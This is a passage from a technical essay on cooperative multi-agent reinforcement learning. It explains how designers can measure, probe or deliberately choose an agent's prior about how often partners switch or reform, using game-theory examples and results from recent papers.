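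## Finding and choosing a prior that nobody wrote down

A designer who wants to know an agent's prior can count the partners in its training pool, test the trained agent, or examine the internal state of its network. The pool gives the frequencies the agent trained on, although the network may not have learned them exactly. Tests show what the agent learned, but different priors can produce the same behaviour.

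### Counting the training partners

If the partners follow scripts, the frequencies are in the training code. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Overcooked, a game in which two players make and serve soup in a shared kitchen. The partner is faster at one of two jobs, and the agent decides which job the partner does. In one experiment, half of the 600-step training episodes switch to a different partner at a random point between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through.

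These numbers determine the switching rate h at every step. It is zero for the first 180 steps, jumps to about 0.002, climbs to about 0.004 by step 420, and is then zero again. It climbs because the switches are spread evenly over these steps while fewer and fewer episodes remain without one. After a switch, h is zero for the rest of the episode. The test switches all came exactly halfway through the episode, within the range of steps where switches occurred in training. Soup production dropped after each switch and then recovered in all three kitchens. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for this pool would give no probability to a switch at step 500 or to a second switch.

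If the partners are themselves networks, the designer has to run them and count how often they change. If h is 0.0001, about 1 per cent of hundred-round games contain a change, so 10,000 games give about 100 changes, enough to estimate h to within about 20 per cent. If 200,000 games contain no change, h is very probably below 0.00000015. The designer should run the partners against the finished agent, because a partner that reforms only when the agent offers to cooperate will never reform against an agent that always defects.

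A list of training partners is not enough to determine the prior if their frequencies change during training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes TALENTS, a method that groups partners' strategies into clusters and draws one cluster per training episode, with probabilities that depend on the agent's recent scores. In one kitchen, the method came to favour unskilled partners. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) adds a new partner at each stage of training and draws uniformly from all partners so far. With 20 stages of equal length, every partner is equally common in the final stage, but over the whole run the agent meets the oldest about 72 times as often as the newest.

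### Timing the return of cooperation

To find out what the agent learned, a designer can freeze it, give it a scripted partner that reforms, and run the recovery calculation backwards. In the stag hunt where both types slip one time in twenty, the odds of reform rise from about h/18 after a long run of hares to about 7,620h after three stags and 144,800h after four. The agent hunts stag when they pass 3.5, so if it needs exactly four good rounds, h lies between 3.5/144,800 and 3.5/7,620:

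| Good rounds needed | Switching rate h |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.0086 to 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.00046 to 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.000024 to 0.00046 |
| 5 | 0.0000013 to 0.000024 |

A wait of four rounds leaves a nearly twentyfold range for h, and calculating even that range requires knowing how often the agent expects partners to slip. If it expects slips 15 per cent of the time, each stag multiplies the odds by only 5.7 and the agent needs odds of 6 to 1. The same four-round wait then implies an h between 0.0040 and 0.022, which doesn't overlap with the first range.

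Varying the length of the bad run may not help distinguish one prior from another. For example, one agent might expect 5 per cent slips and have h = 0.0001, while another expects 15 per cent slips and has h = 0.01. If both start from even odds, each waits for 2, 3, 4 and 4 good rounds after bad runs of one, two, three and twenty rounds respectively.

Different payoffs would separate them. If hunting hare earned 2 points instead of 3, the agent that expects more slips would need only 3 good rounds, while the other would still need 4. If it earned 3.3, the first agent would need 5 and the other 4. This works only if the payoffs varied in training and the agent can see them. Using an agent that also makes forecasts is easier, as the PPI networks of Weis and colleagues and MeLIBA's decoder do. After twenty hares, the forecast probability of a stag would be about 5 per cent for one agent and 16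 per cent for the other.

An agent's caution can also be mistaken for a prior with a low switching rate. If an agent wanted to be 95 per cent sure of its partner before hunting stag, a wait of four rounds would imply values of h more than five times as high as those in the table.

In the prisoner's dilemma, short-sightedness has the same effect. Suppose h is 0.01 and the agent looks only 15 rounds ahead, as in PPI's simulations. Its belief must reach 7.7 per cent before the one-point test from earlier is worthwhile, so it waits 8 rounds after a failed test. If 81 rounds remained after the next test, a designer who assumed that the agent planned to the end would estimate h at about 0.0017, roughly a sixth of its true value. Repeating the experiment later in the game would expose the error. If only 21 rounds remained after the test, the short-sighted agent would still wait 8 rounds, but an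 agent that planned to the end with h at 0.0017 would wait about 30.

Failed training is harder to rule out. Agents trained on the same pool from different starting weights should have the same prior, so if some test their partners and others never do, the prior can't explain the difference. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out failed training, since agents in Norman and Clune's maze learned never to move in all five runs of both methods. A better check is to write a simple forgiving policy by hand and score it on the training pool. If it scores higher than the trained agent, training fell short of the optimum, and the agent's reluctance is not evidence about its prior.

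### Reading the network's state

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to recover a fact from a network's internal state. Mon-Williams and colleagues used probes to recover the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They worked best on agents that had trained with many partners and could choose the partner's job, and much less well on agents that had no influence over their partner.

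Agents trained with a single partner fell in between. Their training gave them no reason to tell partners apart, but the probes could partly do so from the agents' internal states. A network may therefore carry information about its partner that it has never learned to act on. The untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues and the plain recurrent agent in Treasure Hunt also suggest this.

A probe used to find the agent's prior can also mislead, because it learns from the frequencies in its own training data. Suppose a network's state simply records the partner's moves in the stag hunt. After two good rounds, a probe trained on games where h is 0.01 will put the chance that the partner has reformed at 80 per cent. A probe trained on the same network, but on games where h is 0.0001, will put it at 4 per cent, and neither figure is the agent's belief.

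To find out whether the information affects behaviour, researchers must change it and watch what the agent does. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose copying an agent's final memory state into a new episode. In the stag hunt, one could copy the state from a game with a reliable partner into a game where the partner has only hunted hare. If the agent then hunts stag, something in that state is causing the choice. Changing only the part that the probe reads would test more precisely whether the agent uses the decoded belief.

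### Matching the partners the agent will meet

Designers who know what prior they are giving an agent can also choose it. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) call the prior over partners "often neglected" in work on cooperation with strangers. The obvious choice is a prior that matches how often the agent is expected to meet each type of partner. If those expected frequencies are right and training succeeds, no other policy gets a higher average reward.

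But designers rarely have good data on how often bad partners reform, and the two errors aren't equally harmful. In the stag hunt, an agent with h at 0.0001 waits two rounds longer after a reform than one with h at 0.01, and so loses 2 points. The agent with the higher rate sometimes trusts an unreliable partner that has hunted stag by accident, and loses about 0.8 points per hundred rounds as a result. Of these two rates, the higher is therefore better when bad partners take less than about 250 rounds to reform on average.

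### Adding partners that reform

A designer can instead add reforming partners to the training set, regardless of how often real partners reform. This gives reform some probability under the prior and gives the network practice with it. Mon-Williams and colleagues showed that a plain recurrent network trained with switches can handle one, but they did not test an agent trained without any.

Making rare reforms common enough in training for the agent to learn from them also makes the agent expect them. One remedy is to draw reforming partners a hundred times too often and count the scores from those games at a hundredth of their value, which leaves the average that training maximises unchanged. This gives the algorithm more examples but doesn't strengthen the average incentive to forgive, so it may not be enough.

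Raising h without such a correction brings cooperation back sooner, but the agent loses more to partners that haven't reformed. The next table is for the prisoner's dilemma, with an agent that runs the one-point test whenever its belief exceeds 5 per cent. The pretender is the partner from earlier that passes the test and then betrays the agent.

| Switching rate h | Wait after a failed test | Agent's loss per 100 rounds to an always-defector | Agent's loss per 100 rounds to a pretender |
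|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52 rounds | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.01 | 6 rounds | 14 points | 11 points |
| above 0.05 | 1 round | 50 points | 25 points |

Raising h from 0.001 to 0.01 shortens the average delay before the agent tests a truly reformed partner by about 23 rounds, and each round saved is worth a point if enough of the game is left. The agent also loses 9 more points per hundred rounds to a pretender and 12 more to a plain defector, so pretending is no worse for the agent than open defection. But when h is above 0.05, the partner earns more by pretending than by reforming, so a very forgiving agent could discourage the reform it was trained to expect.

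### Limiting the worst regret

Villin and colleagues let an adversary choose how often the agent meets each partner. They tried two adversaries. One minimises the agent's score, and the other maximises its regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score with that partner. They tested both in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine training partners. Each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

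| How training chose partners | Average score | Lowest score with any partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| To lower the agent's score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| To raise the agent's regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

An agent can't get more than 3 points from a partner that always defects, so the score-lowering adversary mostly chose that partner. The agent learned to defect, but it met almost no cooperators and never learned how to respond to one. An adversary that maximizes regret avoids this problem, because an agent that defects against an always-defector has no regret, and the adversary then chooses other partners.

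Regret is a promising criterion for reformed partners. If a partner reforms in round 21 of a hundred-round game, an agent that never cooperates again has a regret of almost 80 points, while an agent that tests an always-defector three times, losing one point each time, has a regret of only 3. If the adversary could choose reformed partners, it would therefore keep sending them to an unforgiving agent. The solution is also Bayes-optimal for the partner frequencies the adversary finally chooses, so the designer can write those frequencies down as the prior.

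In a harder cooking game, agents trained with the score-lowering adversary did better on most measures than those trained with the regret-raising one. They averaged 267 points with the training partners, compared with 232 for regret and 210 for equal frequencies. Training with equal frequencies should have given the highest average, because it maximises that average. The choice of partners evidently affects how well training works as well as which prior the agents learn.

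Regret also has drawbacks. It doesn't depend on how likely a partner is, so a one-in-a-million reform can shape the agent as much as a common one. Some regret is also unavoidable. Wang and colleagues give the example of two players who must pick different objects at the same time. No agent can do well with both a partner that always takes one object and a partner that always takes the other.

An adversary that designs partners from scratch may also produce useless ones. Wang and colleagues show this in a five-round game where matching moves earn a point, but either player can end the game, which loses both players a point. When they trained a partner only to maximise regret, it was almost certain to end the game in over a third of the possible situations. ROTATE therefore also rewards a partner for being able to do well with some other player, from any situation that comes up in training.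 With this reward, the partner almost never ended the game. ROTATE's agents had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in five of six tasks. A moderate reward of this kind worked better than a large one.

ROTATE would need changes before it could train an agent to forgive. Its partners act only on the current state, so they can't defect for twenty rounds and then start cooperating unless the state includes the history. The competence requirement also makes ROTATE less likely to produce partners that defect whatever the agent does.

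### Writing the belief by hand

Designers can train the policy but specify the belief update themselves, as TALENTS does with the fixed-share algorithm described earlier. In one test, a different partner took over after 1,200 of 2,400 steps. A version that didn't allow for switching failed to adapt and earned less in the second half. An earlier paper on the method, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), attributes this to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the original partner.

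The advantage is that a designer can read the allowance for switching and change it without retraining the policy. But the allowance isn't necessarily a switching rate in the Bayesian sense. After every step, TALENTS redistributes 40 per cent of the total weight equally among the clusters. It also raises the probability that each cluster gave to the partner's move to the power 0.2, so evidence of 19 to 1 counts as only 1.8 to 1. With these settings and the two types in the stag hunt, the weight on the reliable type would never rise above about 0.67, however long the partner hunted stag. A Bayesian with that belief would never join the partner, but TALENTS would join after the partner had hunted stag twice, because it acts on whichever cluster has the most weight.

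Because TALENTS acts on the leading cluster, it is also unsuitable for testing a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where a small chance of reform can justify a test.

A simpler addition is an alarm that goes off when the agent's rewards change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried several alarms on a task whose goal changed partway through training. One took an average of 104 episodes to react, but had already given about 298 false alarms before the change. Another took 251 episodes and gave about 11. The task changed, rather than a partner during a game, but the trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms is the same. A reward-based alarm would also miss a partner's reform hidden by mutual defection, because the agent's rewards would stay the same.

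### What papers report about their partners

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that training partners in research on cooperation with strangers are mostly simple rules or frozen policies. The theory is broader. *Shapley Machine* (2025) distinguishes formal models in which teammates can change within an episode from models in which they change only between episodes. Six recent papers on adapting to partners describe their training as follows:

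| Paper | How training draws partners | Changes of type within a training episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Speeds for each job from six listed values | One switch in half the episodes, at a stated range of times |
| Weis and colleagues | Half fixed partners, half other learners | None for fixed partners; learners adapt |
| Wang and colleagues | Uniformly from a growing set | None described |
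| Villin and colleagues | Equal or adversarial frequencies | None described |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | By cluster, with probabilities that depend on scores | None; a switch only in testing |
| Luo and Li | Several stated kinds of fixed and learning partner | None described; in some runs, a reset halfway through training |

Only Mon-Williams and colleagues give a rate of switching during training episodes. In most of the other papers, the procedure implies that partners keep one type, but none of these papers presents this as something the agent will learn to assume about partners. The TALENTS paper comes close, because its formal model includes a probability that the partner's strategy changes at each step, but its training program draws one strategy and keeps it for the whole episode. These six papers are not a representative sample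 of the field.

For others to examine an agent's prior, a paper would need to report:

- each kind of partner and how often the agent met it, both over the whole of training and at the end
- the chance that a partner changes type in each round, which types it can change to, and whether the change depends on the agent's moves
- how often partners slip
- the rewards used in training, including any temporary bonuses, the weight on future rewards, and the length of the game
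- how many training episodes contained a partner that behaved badly for a long time and then reformed
- the results of each training run separately, with the saved weights of any partners that were themselves learning
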